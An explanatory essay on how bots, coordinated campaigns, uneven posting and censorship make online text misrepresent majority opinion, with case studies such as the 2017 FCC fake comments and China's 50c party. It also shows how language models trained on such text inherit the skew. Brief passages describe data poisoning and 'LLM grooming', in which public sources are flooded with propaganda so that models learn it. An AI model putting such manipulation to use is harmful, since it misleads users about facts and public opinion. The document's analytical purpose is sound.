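# How Propaganda, Bots and Contaminated Training Data Misrepresent Majority Opinion

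## Online text as evidence of what most people think

Researchers, journalists and developers of language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text) often use web text as a record of public opinion because it is plentiful and cheap to collect. But the number of texts that express a view does not show how many people hold it. A view can appear in more texts because its supporters post more than other people do or because someone pays for fake accounts, and in fewer because a government deletes what its supporters write, even if the number of supporters stays the same.

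The 2020 US presidential election is a useful test of online polls because the result is known. *Election Polls on Social Media* (Scarano, Vasudevan et al., 2024) estimated that users of Twitter (now X), where anyone with an account can post a poll, posted about 130,000 polls on the race that year, which drew over 20 million votes. In the 1,440 polls identified as gauging support for the candidates, Donald Trump averaged 58%, compared with 42% in conventional surveys. Joe Biden won with a majority of the votes cast. The conventional surveys understated Trump's support but had the right winner. The large number of votes in the Twitter polls did not prevent error, and it was not a count of distinct voters, since one account could vote in any number of polls.

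In 2010 Tumasjan and colleagues counted the tweets that named each party before the 2009 German federal election, and reported that the counts matched the vote shares with an error of only 1.65%. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) notes that the error rose to 2.13% when the count ran up to election day, and that only half of the papers using the method had called their elections correctly. One reply, which *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012) lists among the sceptical papers, is titled "Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009". Tumasjan and colleagues had left out the Pirate Party, which had a large online following and led all parties in tweets but took about 2% of the vote.

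Language models can make a similar mistake. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulated group discussions among AI agents, 80% of which privately opposed a policy. After most agents went along with the policy in discussion, the researchers asked each dissenting agent what share of the group was privately against it. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated 49% on average, and 58% of them estimated less than half. A simulated meeting is very different from the web, so the result is only evidence that a model can mistake visible behaviour for private opinion.

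This matters because some researchers now use models in place of survey respondents. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a survey of about 60,000 Americans. When they asked the model twenty times to answer as one member of a demographic group, its answers varied far less than the real group's. A narrow majority could therefore look nearly unanimous. Asking the model directly for the percentages worked better.

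### Frequencies and headcounts

Four terms keep the things being counted apart:

- Majority signal: an observed frequency, such as a share of posts, votes or documents, that someone takes to show what most people think.
- Genuine majority view: the view that more than half of a named population holds, counting each person once.
- Visible share: the proportion of collected text on a question that supports a given view.
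- Majoritarian benchmark: a test that scores a model by its agreement with the view, or the distribution of views, attributed to most people.

The claim that "most people think so" is neither true nor false unless it specifies a population. Liu (2026) gives an example in *Digital Hegemony and the Reification of Taiwan's "Unification-Independence" Dichotomy*. Surveys in Taiwan find six distinct camps on the island's future, from immediate unification with China to immediate independence. When a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek was prompted in Chinese about countries that regard Taiwan as sovereign, the output stated that there was a broad international consensus that Taiwan is part of China, and that the great majority of countries accept this. Even if that is accurate as a count of governments, it is not evidence of what people in Taiwan or anywhere else think.

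Web text usually doesn't show which population its writers belong to. *Why Social Media Data Don't Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, an article from the Norwegian university NTNU, notes that some comments on Norwegian Facebook pages probably come from outside Norway, and that some authors may be bots (accounts that software runs wholly or partly). Web text also gives more weight to people who post often, since one enthusiast may write a thousand posts while a thousand other people write nothing.

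Asking people what others think does not solve the problem, because people often misjudge it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites worldwide polling in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to address climate change, while people believed that only 43% would. A majority can thus look like a minority to its own members. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku, closely predicted the size of this gap when given data on each country, including the true level of willingness. The task was to predict the misperception, so the model was not wrong to reproduce it. But people also post their guesses about others' views online, and a model trained on that text learns from those guesses as well.

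Benchmarks based on majority opinion can count opinions better than web text does, but still leave unclear which population that majority represents. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), for example, bases the majority view of each statement on about 23 raters from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's paid-task site.

### How text reaches a model

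Most people never publish anything online about most questions. A web crawl, an automated collection of pages, saves copies of whatever its software can reach. Common Crawl is a large public archive of such copies. A crawl has no list of people to check its pages against. It may miss pages behind a login, and it cannot include pages that a censor removed beforehand.

Before developers train a model on crawled web text, they discard spam and low-quality text and delete duplicates. Deleting duplicates removes some of the copies that an organised campaign produces, though reworded copies may survive. It can also reduce a statement that ten thousand real people posted to a single document. Filtering therefore changes how often a view appears in the data, but neither the original nor the filtered frequency measures how many people hold that view.

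Pretraining comes next, and it is here that frequency most easily takes the place of headcount. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose that one opening phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by "support" 70 times and by "oppose" 30 times. If the model gives "support" the probability *p* and "oppose" the rest, its average penalty is

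−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. The 70 occurrences may come from seventy authors or from one author with seventy websites, and the sum is the same. Real models work with much longer contexts, including clues about who is writing and where, so they do not simply echo the shares in their corpus. Still, the penalty contains no term for the number of people behind the words.

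A pretrained model only continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. Those examples and ratings reflect the people who supplied them and the instructions those people were given. These people may be few, and they are seldom a representative sample of any public.

Many AI products use retrieval, in which software searches the web when a user asks a question and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. Ten pages that agree can then be mistaken for ten independent sources. The risk is greatest in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages, because a search returns whatever anyone has published.

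### Four sources of error

Even without bots or bad faith, some people post far more than others. Pew Research Center (2021) followed a representative sample of US adults on Twitter for three months and found that the most active quarter wrote 97% of the sample's tweets. In *Politics on Twitter*, Bestvater, Shah and colleagues (2022) attributed 78% of political tweets from US adults to people aged 50 and over. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint on political posting, describes the same pattern across platforms and countries, with a few people posting and many reading silently.

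The people who join a debate can also differ from the platform's other users. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, call this participation bias. They distinguish it from selection bias, which is the difference between a platform's users and the population at large. They collected about 3 million tweets on gun violence and removed those from bots. They used surveys to find how different groups answered eight questions. For example, 86% of Democratic men said controlling gun violence mattered more than protecting gun rights, compared with 20% of Republican men. They then estimated which mix of groups would best explain the opinions on Twitter across all eight questions. Twitter's users were 60% Democratic and 35% Republican, but by this estimate the people in the gun debate were 59% Republican.

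Based on these figures, if the debate had the same party mix as Twitter as a whole, support for controlling gun violence would be about 65%, leaving aside users of neither party. With the debate's actual mix, it is about 50%, so the majority disappears even though nobody has changed their mind. The estimate assumes that people express the same views online as they give to pollsters, which may not hold for a subject as heated as guns.

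Coordinated or automated posting adds text or votes without a matching number of people who hold the views expressed. In a coordinated campaign, a few actors publish through many accounts or sites, often hiding the common source. Astroturfing is a coordinated campaign that poses as spontaneous support from ordinary people. When the US communications regulator invited comments on its internet rules in 2017, 18 million of the 22 million it received were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Internal documents described by Fortune (2021) show that the industry took part to create an appearance of "widespread grassroots support".

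It can be hard to tell how much of a distortion was bought and how much comes from some groups of real people taking part more than others. Scarano and colleagues bought votes for their own test polls and found that Twitter included them in the public count but not in the private count, which only the person who posted the poll could see. They then asked 984 people who had posted election polls for their private counts. Only 22 replied, and in those polls 57% of the public votes were missing from the private count. In a control poll among university colleagues, with no purchased votes, the figure was 40%. The study gives good reason to suspect manipulation, but it does not show that manipulation produced Trump's lead in the polls. UMass Amherst, the lead researchers' university, seems to have overstated the finding when it announced that questionable votes had significantly skewed the polls.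 The 22 polls averaged 60% for Trump, hardly more than the 58% for the whole set, and the people who wrote and shared election polls leaned to the right anyway.

Censorship removes opinions from online text. The German broadcaster DW notes that China censors any public mention of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. A crawl of Chinese pages will therefore contain little about it, and readers can't tell from the crawl whether people have no opinion or aren't allowed to publish one. Governments also replace what they censor with state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or selects, whether or not it is labeled as such.

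Training choices can skew a model's answers even when the underlying text is sound. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites evidence that small amounts of politically slanted material in post-training can shift a model's positions, including on topics the material did not cover. Liu says Chinese developers have built the official position on Taiwan into their models, as Chinese regulation requires. The regulation makes this likely, but a model simply trained on a lot of state media might give the same answer, so the cause cannot be determined from the answer alone.

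Of these four, only coordinated posting and censorship deliberately corrupt the record. Uneven participation leaves an accurate record of what people chose to post, but readers mistake it for a poll. Training choices may also be deliberate, but they change only the model.

Training-data contamination here means that a training corpus contains campaign material. Placing material there to change a model's behaviour is data poisoning. In *LLM Grooming*, Danet (2025) uses "data poisoning" only for attacks on datasets that developers curate, and "LLM grooming" for flooding public sources with propaganda so that models will learn it in training or find it through retrieval.

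Computer scientists more often use "contamination" to mean the leaking of test questions or answers into training data. Gong and colleagues face this problem because their survey came out in March 2023 and the training data of the model they tested run to October 2023, so the data may include summaries of the results. Such a leak makes a model look better at estimating majority opinion than it is, whereas campaign material in the training data would tend to make its estimates worse.

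### False claims and false majorities

In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese chatbots about a claim that Taiwan was withholding voting notices to keep opposition turnout down in a recall election. One of them, Yuanbao, repeated the claim as true. The claim could be checked without opinion research, because Taiwan's election commission had announced that local officials would send the notices before the vote, as the law requires.

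Suppose the chatbot had said instead that most Taiwanese voters opposed the recall. No document about the conduct of the election could refute that, because a claim about what most people think can only be checked against the people themselves. Somebody would have to ask the voters or wait for them to vote. Most people in a population may also believe something untrue. A model that reports their belief accurately is right about the majority, and is wrong only if it presents the belief as fact.

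### Why anyone would use the majority as a standard

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests why a developer might want a model to follow the majority despite these difficulties. Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality and cannot all be argued into one doctrine. Building a single doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose some people's values on the rest. Gabriel looks instead for fair procedures, including some that add up individual views.

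An AI system can continuously collect and combine people's preferences. Gabriel doubts this approach because preferences are often inconsistent, and maximising their satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed. A majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. If three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists showed that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some mild-looking condition.

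Gabriel sees a stronger case for voting on principles. Groups may decide better than individuals, more people end up living under rules they have endorsed, and giving each person one vote treats everyone as equals. Voting can also make the result legitimate, because people have actively endorsed it and it binds them in a way that a good argument alone would not.

The arguments for majority rule mostly don't apply to a majority inferred from web text. Treating people equally means counting each person once, and a share of documents doesn't do that. A majority's legitimacy also depends on people endorsing something, and people who post about guns or Taiwan have not agreed to set a machine's values. A careful survey can count people equally, but answering it is still not the same as voting.

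Gabriel also argues that inference from large bodies of human-generated data cannot by itself determine the right values for an AI system, because people's beliefs about what they ought to do can be mistaken. This objection would apply even to a perfect count of what people believe. People in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality in case people today are making similar errors.

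## How a minority view can look like the majority view

A simple formula shows how a visible share can differ from a headcount. Suppose a population of *N* people divides between view A and view B, with a share *t* holding A. Each A-holder writes *a* posts on average and each B-holder writes *b*. These averages include the people who post nothing. A campaign then adds *m* posts in favour of A. The visible share of A is

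*v* = (*Nta* + *m*) / (*Nta* + *N*(1 − *t*)*b* + *m*).

If there is no campaign and both sides post at the same rate, *v* equals *t* and the text reflects opinion accurately. Suppose *N* is 1,000,000, *t* is 0.40 and everyone writes one post, so A has 400,000 posts and B has 600,000. If a campaign adds 200,000 posts for A, each view has 600,000 and B's majority no longer shows in the posts. One more post would put A ahead, although the campaign wrote only 16.7% of the 1.2 million posts.

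The size of campaign needed for a tie depends on how small the minority is. With one post per person in a population of a million, it works out as follows:

| People who hold A | Campaign posts needed for a tie | Campaign's share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 40% | 200,000 | 16.7% |
| 25% | 500,000 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 800,000 | 44.4% |

To match the majority, the campaign never has to write more than half of the text, even for a view that nobody holds. It also needs fewer posts when most people are silent. If only one person in a hundred writes a post, the campaign for the 40% minority needs 2,000 posts instead of 200,000, although its share of all posts is still 16.7%.

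A minority can also draw level with no campaign at all, if its members post more. Without campaign posts, the formula rearranges to

*v* / (1 − *v*) = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × (*a* / *b*).

The ratio of posts supporting view A to posts supporting view B equals the ratio of A-holders to B-holders, multiplied by the ratio of their average posts per person. A 40% minority produces as many posts as the majority if its members post 1.5 times as much on average. If they post twice as much, they produce 57% of the posts.

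### Deletion and filtering

Censorship can produce the same tie without fake posts. In the million-person example, if a government deletes one third of B's 600,000 posts, each side has 400,000. Real people wrote all the remaining posts, so software that looks for bots or copied text will find nothing wrong.

Filters can have this effect by accident. The formula can account for them by multiplying each group's number of posts by the fraction that the filter keeps. If the fractions are equal, they cancel out. But if a quality filter keeps 90% of A's 400,000 posts and 60% of B's 600,000, perhaps because B's supporters write less formally, each side is left with 360,000.

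Removing exact copies helps when a campaign repeats the same text. If all 200,000 campaign posts are identical, only one remains and A falls back to 40%. If the campaign rewords each post, all 200,000 remain and A and B stay tied. The filter can even make the distortion worse. Suppose that 300,000 of the B-holders had signed the same petition text. Removing copies would reduce their posts to one, and A, with its reworded campaign posts intact, would have two thirds of the total.

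Rewording a comment takes little work. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) found a sentence template in the 2017 comments to the US communications regulator. The template had six slots, each with two to five interchangeable words or phrases. For example, "urge" could be "advocate" or "encourage", and "the internet" could be "the web". Together, the choices allow 1,440 versions of the sentence. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) found 86,237 comments that arrived in the same second and followed the same pattern, though no two were identical.

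Software can look for near copies too. Hitlin and colleagues treated two comments as the same if they scored at least 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A lower threshold would catch more rewording, but it would also start to count similar comments that real people wrote independently as copies.

### Working backwards from the text

Someone who has collected a set of posts can count *v*, but usually doesn't know *t*, *a*, *b* or *m*. They may still have a rough idea of how many posts could be fake (measured bot shares vary a lot). Let *c* be the largest share of posts that could be fake. If all of these fakes support A, removing them leaves A with (*v* − *c*) of the original posts out of the (1 − *c*) that remain. If they all support B, A keeps its whole *v* out of the same remainder. A's share of the genuine posts therefore lies between

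(*v* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) and *v* / (1 − *c*),

with any result below 0 read as 0 and any result above 1 read as 1.

If a view has 55% of the posts, and up to 20% of all posts may be fake, its share of the genuine posts is between 44% and 69%, so the data do not show which view has the majority. To be certain that the view has the majority, the lower limit must be above one half. This requires *v* > (1 + *c*)/2, where *v* is the view's share of all posts and *c* is the largest share of all posts that could be fake. If up to 20% are fake, the view needs more than 60% of all posts. If it has 55%, fewer than 10% of all posts can be fake.

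These limits come from econometrics. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) studies what can be learned from data when some unknown part of it is wrong. An earlier working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), also derives the limits and proves that they are tight, meaning that they can't be narrowed without further information. Horowitz and Manski conclude that reporting the range makes more sense than looking for a single best estimate.

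They distinguish two kinds of bad data. In their "contaminated" model, errors occur independently of the truth, so the good records still represent the whole population, and the limits above apply. Their "corrupted" model drops that assumption, and the range widens to between *v* − *c* and *v* + *c*. Suppose, for example, that 20% of accounts have been hijacked and have posted something their owners did not write, and we want to know what all the owners think. The hijacked owners might all hold A or all hold B, whatever appeared under their names. If 55% of posts support A, the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and A would need more than 70% of the posts to be sure of a majority.

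A limit on the share of fake posts can show which view most genuine posts express, but not which view most people hold. If 68% of all posts support view A and at most 20% of all posts are fake, then at least 60% of the genuine posts support A. But if people who hold A post twice as often as people who hold B, 60% of genuine posts corresponds to only 43% of people.

### How unequal real posting is

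A twofold difference in posting is small compared with those on real platforms. The Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* tracked a random sample of US adults with public accounts for a year from June 2018. Ten per cent of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. The 6% of users who were especially political wrote 73% of them.

In the same study, people who strongly disapproved of President Trump made up 48% of the public and 55% of Twitter users, but posted 72% of the political tweets. By a rough calculation, the ratio of this group to everyone else was 1.3 times as high on Twitter as in the public, and heavier posting multiplied it by a further 2.1. Heavier posting therefore contributed more to the distortion than the make-up of Twitter's users did. The researchers did not classify the opinions in the tweets, so the 72% figure is not a measure of how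 many criticised Trump. The 48% figure also does not make disapproval a minority view, because the other 52% included people who disapproved less strongly.

Strong supporters of President Trump were also more active than average, making up 15% of users and writing 25% of political tweets. People without strong feelings about him either way were the most underrepresented. They were about 30% of users but wrote only 3% of political tweets.

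Age also skews political discussion on Twitter. Bestvater and colleagues found that people aged 50 and over made up 24% of US adult users but wrote 78% of the political tweets, so an older user wrote, on average, about eleven times as many as a younger one. If a question divided users strictly by age, the view of about a quarter of them would fill more than three quarters of the discussion.

Posting is also concentrated among a few users on other platforms. Gutelle (2024) reports Pew data on TikTok in which the most active quarter of users posted 98% of the videos. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. The most active 10% wrote half of the comments, while the least active half wrote 15%. These figures are not directly comparable with the much more unequal ones for Twitter, because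 Kim and Noh counted only people who had commented at least once, whereas the Pew samples include people who never post. Inequality on Naver was greatest for politics, and it rose during presidential elections and on the most popular articles, so a few people dominated the discussions most likely to be taken for public opinion. Kim and Noh found too little bot-like repetition to explain the pattern.

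Unequal posting biases the visible share only if heavy posters hold a different mix of views from everyone else. If the mix is the same, *a* equals *b* and the visible share is right on average, but less precise. For example, if 100 people in a sample of 1,000 write 97% of the posts in equal amounts, the usual formula for weighted samples shows that the posts carry about as much information as an equal-weight sample of 106 people. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to between 9 and 10. This random error hardly matters in a crawl with millions of authors, but the bias from a difference between *a* and *b* does not shrink as the crawl grows.

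*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) gives good reason to expect such a difference. Törnberg used two large national surveys that asked Americans how they voted and how often they posted about politics. On both Facebook and Twitter (X by the second survey), people whose feelings about the two parties were further apart posted more often, and moderates posted least.

The balance of posts can also shift quickly without a similar shift among users. Törnberg weights voters by how often they posted and estimates that Democrats had a 56-point lead on Twitter in 2020, while Republicans had a modest lead by 2024, a swing of about 73 points. The platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, because many Democrats had kept visiting but stopped posting. The figures are approximate, since they depend on people's own reports and on a rough conversion of answers such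 as "multiple times per day" into a number of posts, but rounding is unlikely to explain a swing this large. Models trained on posts from 2020 and from 2024 would have learned from very different partisan mixes, even without bots.

The part of a social network that one person sees can be more misleading than the total. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, show that a rare behaviour can look common to many people if the network's well-connected members show it. In a simple example, four people who hold view B follow only a fifth person, who holds view A. Each of the four sees unanimous support for A, although only 20% of the group hold it.

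### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all data alike, without blocking or slowing some sites. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules in 2015, proposed repealing them in 2017 and voted to repeal them that December. Most of the roughly 22 million public comments it received on the proposal were fake. Investigators later traced many of the fakes, and pollsters asked voters the same question, which makes it possible to compare several ways of reading the same comments.

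Both sides of the debate had fake comments in their favour. According to the New York Attorney General's investigation, an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The firms it hired put real people's names and addresses on the comments, in one case using a stolen database. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators did not identify. In total, about 9.3 million fake comments were against repeal, slightly more than the number in favour.

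Emprata, a data consultancy, found in August 2017 that 60% of the raw comments opposed repeal and 39% supported it, as CIO Dive reports. Broadband for America paid for the study, according to The Register (2017), so the result at least went against the client's interest. Emprata warned in its *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* that the FCC had not verified who was commenting, which made it difficult to tell genuine comments from others. The Technology Policy Institute classified a sample of 220,000 comments from the full set and found almost the same balance, 61% to 39%.

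With about 80% of the comments fake, the limits derived above run from 0% to 100%, so the raw balance alone gives no information about how the genuine comments split. The investigators' count of fakes on each side makes an estimate possible. If 61% of the 22 million comments opposed repeal, that is 13.4 million, and subtracting 9.3 million fakes leaves about 4.1 million. The same subtraction reduces the 8.6 million comments for repeal to about 0.1 million. On these figures, roughly 98% of the remaining comments opposed repeal.

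The second remainder is a small difference between two large, rounded numbers, so rounding could change the 98% figure substantially. Opponents of repeal would still have the majority as long as they had at least 52% of the raw comments. Investigators did not identify the remaining comments as fake, but that does not establish that they were real.

An analyst who removed the fakes on only one side would have reached the opposite conclusion. The Technology Policy Institute found about 9 million comments with addresses from a disposable email service, and more than 95% of them opposed repeal. After it removed these, 68% of the remaining comments in its sample favoured repeal, though its rounded figures imply about 65%. Removing them was reasonable, and many were probably the Californian's. But the industry's campaign had used real people's details, so filtering out suspicious email addresses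 left most of the campaign's comments in place.

Analyses of the wording had a different weakness. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found at least 1.3 million fake comments for repeal and suspected many more, according to the Benton Institute's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked*. Investigators with access to internal documents later counted more than six times as many. Quartz reports that Kao also identified about 100,000 comments against repeal that followed a template, while the Technology Policy Institute counted 325,498 from one template alone. Some of these template comments could be genuine, since a real person may have chosen the words and signed the comment.

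Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes a survey by Startup Policy Lab, which emailed a random sample of commenters to ask whether they had sent the comment in their name. Among those who replied, 88% of the people listed as supporting repeal said they had not, compared with 4% of those listed as opposing it. This is strong evidence that the campaign for repeal used people's identities without their consent. However, the survey was bound to miss most of the fake comments against repeal, because a disposable address has no owner who can reply, so the 4% figure is poor evidence that nearly all the comments on that side were real.

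Counting only unique comments removes most of the copied material on both sides. Among comments that appeared only once, Emprata counted 1.52 million against repealing net neutrality rules and 23,000 for it, according to Techdirt's *98.5% Of Original Comments To The FCC Oppose Killing Net Neutrality* (2017). *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018), a Stanford report, used about 800,000 comments that Kao had separated from the form letters and fake campaigns, and put opposition to repeal at 99.7%. That percentage comes from a manual check of 1,000 comments, all but three of which opposed repeal (Education Week, 2018). If those 1,000 were chosen at random, the true figure is very likely above 99%.

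The Technology Policy Institute disagrees and says that the unique comments in its sample generally favoured repeal. It sorted comments by 25 recurring phrases, so the comments it called unique may include reworded campaign text that contained none of those phrases. That would explain the conflict, but the institute's summary doesn't give enough detail to be sure. Emprata and Singel used different methods and got results within about a percentage point of each other, which makes those results more credible.

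But unique comments come only from people willing to write something themselves. Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or near copies, and Fortune (2017) notes that many came from legitimate mailing campaigns, which supply a text for real people to send. The most common comment, which Hitlin and colleagues counted 2.8 million times, was a statement against repeal from a campaign website. Nobody can tell from the text how many of those copies had a willing sender. The method also depended on the fakes being repetitive, which Bergstrom and West, in *Democracy*, observe made them fairly easy to detect in 2017. They add that generative AI can now write as many different messages as a campaign wants.

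Surveys at the time found that a large majority opposed repealing net neutrality, though a smaller one than among unique comments. The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* reports that 83% of 1,077 registered voters opposed repeal, including 75% of Republicans. The Program's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* reports 86% opposition among 997 voters after the decision. Both surveys first gave people a short briefing and the arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had reviewed. The results therefore show what voters thought after hearing the arguments, and many may have had no opinion beforehand.

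If the 83% is accurate, voters who opposed repeal outnumbered those who supported it by about five to one. Among unique comments, the ratio was 66 to one by Emprata's count and more than 300 to one by Singel's. Under the formula for unequal posting, an opponent of repeal was between 14 and 70 times as likely as a supporter to write an original comment. The unique comments correctly indicated that most voters opposed repeal, but they made the 17% who did not oppose it look like 1.5% or less.

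## How coordinated campaigns and bots produce apparent opinion

The fake net neutrality comments inflated only the number of comments on each side. Campaigns can also inflate likes, reposts, follower counts or the number of websites that carry a claim. One of the best-documented government campaigns mostly avoids taking sides.

### Government employees posing as ordinary people

Journalists and scholars have long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as 2 million people to post online as if they were ordinary citizens. They are called the 50c party because they were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents, about $0.08, per post. Nobody had good evidence of what they wrote until 2014, when an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Workers had sent the office copies of their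 posts to claim credit for completing assignments. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) extracted 43,757 of these posts from the emails.

More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, contributed 99.3% of the posts. The researchers looked for signs of bots and found none. They also found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, and they guess that posting was part of a government job.

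When the researchers read a random sample of 200 posts, they found none that argued with the government's critics or taunted foreign countries. They then estimated the proportion of posts in each category, using software that doesn't need to label every post correctly. About 80% were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Workers might have sent the office only their most cheerful posts, so the researchers also downloaded 167,977 posts from the accounts named in the emails. Of these, 51% were cheerleading and only 6% were argument.

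Outside Zhanggong, the researchers had to infer which accounts took part, so they chose accounts with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. In a sample of 100 counties, 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading. To test the method, the researchers posed as ordinary citizens, messaged some of the account holders and asked in admiring terms whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of people whom the leak had already identified and 19% of a comparison group who were probably not involved. Only 6.5% replied, but the close match between the first two figures is good evidence that the method found the right people.

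The posts came in bursts, including more than 18,000 around the Qingming festival, when people honour the dead and sometimes protest. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district reported to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to draw attention away from events that might lead to protests.

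This changes how large a share of the discussion a topic takes up, rather than the balance of opinion on it, as in the net neutrality case. A collection of every post that mentioned the riots would exclude the posts about economic development, so it would show the same balance of opinion on the riots as before. But the riots would make up a smaller share of all posts, and patriotic contentment a larger one.

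Cleaning a dataset can also easily remove the wrong posts. King and colleagues examined posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, and found that 65% were arguments or taunts, while only 5% were cheerleading. Deleting combative pro-government posts would probably remove many posts by sincere nationalists and leave most of the campaign in place.

The researchers' best-known estimate is that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They started with the 30,215 posts that workers in Zhanggong reported in one year. The leak named 202 of the 1,031 district accounts that matched their criteria, so they multiplied by 1,031/202 to get 154,216 posts, or 0.531 per internet user. They scaled this up to Jiangxi, which gave 10.65 million posts, and then to China's 618 million internet users.

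The last step seems to contain a mistake. The total for Jiangxi assumes about 20 million internet users in the province, but the researchers then divided that total by 14.68 million, which raised the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to the whole country gives about 328 million posts. Either way, the estimate assumes that one district with an unusually strong revolutionary history is typical of China, and it comes without a margin of error.

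King and colleagues also estimate that one in 178 posts on commercial social media sites was fabricated, out of about 80 billion a year. That ratio corresponds to all 448 million fabricated posts, but they estimate that more than half of these appeared on government sites. Counting only the 212 million on commercial sites gives about one in 380. Both shares are small, though a burst of posts could still dominate a particular site for a day.

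### Counting bots

Automated accounts can repeat a message far more often than government employees can type it, but they are hard to count. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, analysed about 200 million Twitter accounts that posted about at least one of seven events between 2018 and 2021, including elections, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. They used a program called BotHunter, which scores each account from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be a bot, and counted accounts above 0.7 as bots. On average, bots made up 21.9% of the accounts discussing an event, with a peak of 43% for the 2020 US election.

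Ng and Carley attribute 20% of the "chatter" to bots, but they counted accounts, not posts. The accounts they classified as bots tweeted more often than the others, so they probably produced more than 20% of the posts.

The figure also depends on what counts as a bot. Ng and Carley include any automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or builds relationships, whatever its purpose. One bot in their data posted public health updates about the coronavirus. They list 18 academic definitions, and fewer accounts would qualify under those that require a bot to imitate a person or have a malicious purpose.

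Detection errors can matter even more. Suppose that *p* is the true share of bots, a detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the humans. The share of accounts it flags is

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If a detector flags 20% of accounts, catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans, the true share of bots is 12.5%. If it wrongly flags 20% of humans instead, there may be no bots. If it wrongly flags 5% of humans but catches half of the bots, the true share is 33%.

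Bot detectors can make large errors. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) tested Botometer, for years the most widely used detector, in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. In April 2018, Botometer classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because someone had added those accounts to Botometer's training data as examples of humans. But it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. It also missed 36% of the known bots on one list and 61% on another.

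The choice of cut-off can change the result substantially. An earlier study reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019, they got 52% with the same high cut-off and 67% with the more common cut-off of 0.5. They then examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. Many belonged to people who had tweeted only once or had stopped tweeting.

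A second test examined accounts that a published study of tweets about vaccines had listed as bots. Of the 121 accounts available for inspection, 116 showed no sign of automation, and several belonged to doctors and public health researchers. The other five were harmless accounts, such as a feed of job openings.

Botometer has done better in other tests. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes an independent evaluation in which it caught over 90% of the bots in most datasets, although its performance varied a lot with the type of bot. This is compatible with what Gallwitz and Kreil found, because a detector can catch nearly all the bots on a list and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if bots are rare in the population. If 1% of accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of humans, about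 85% of the accounts it flags are human.

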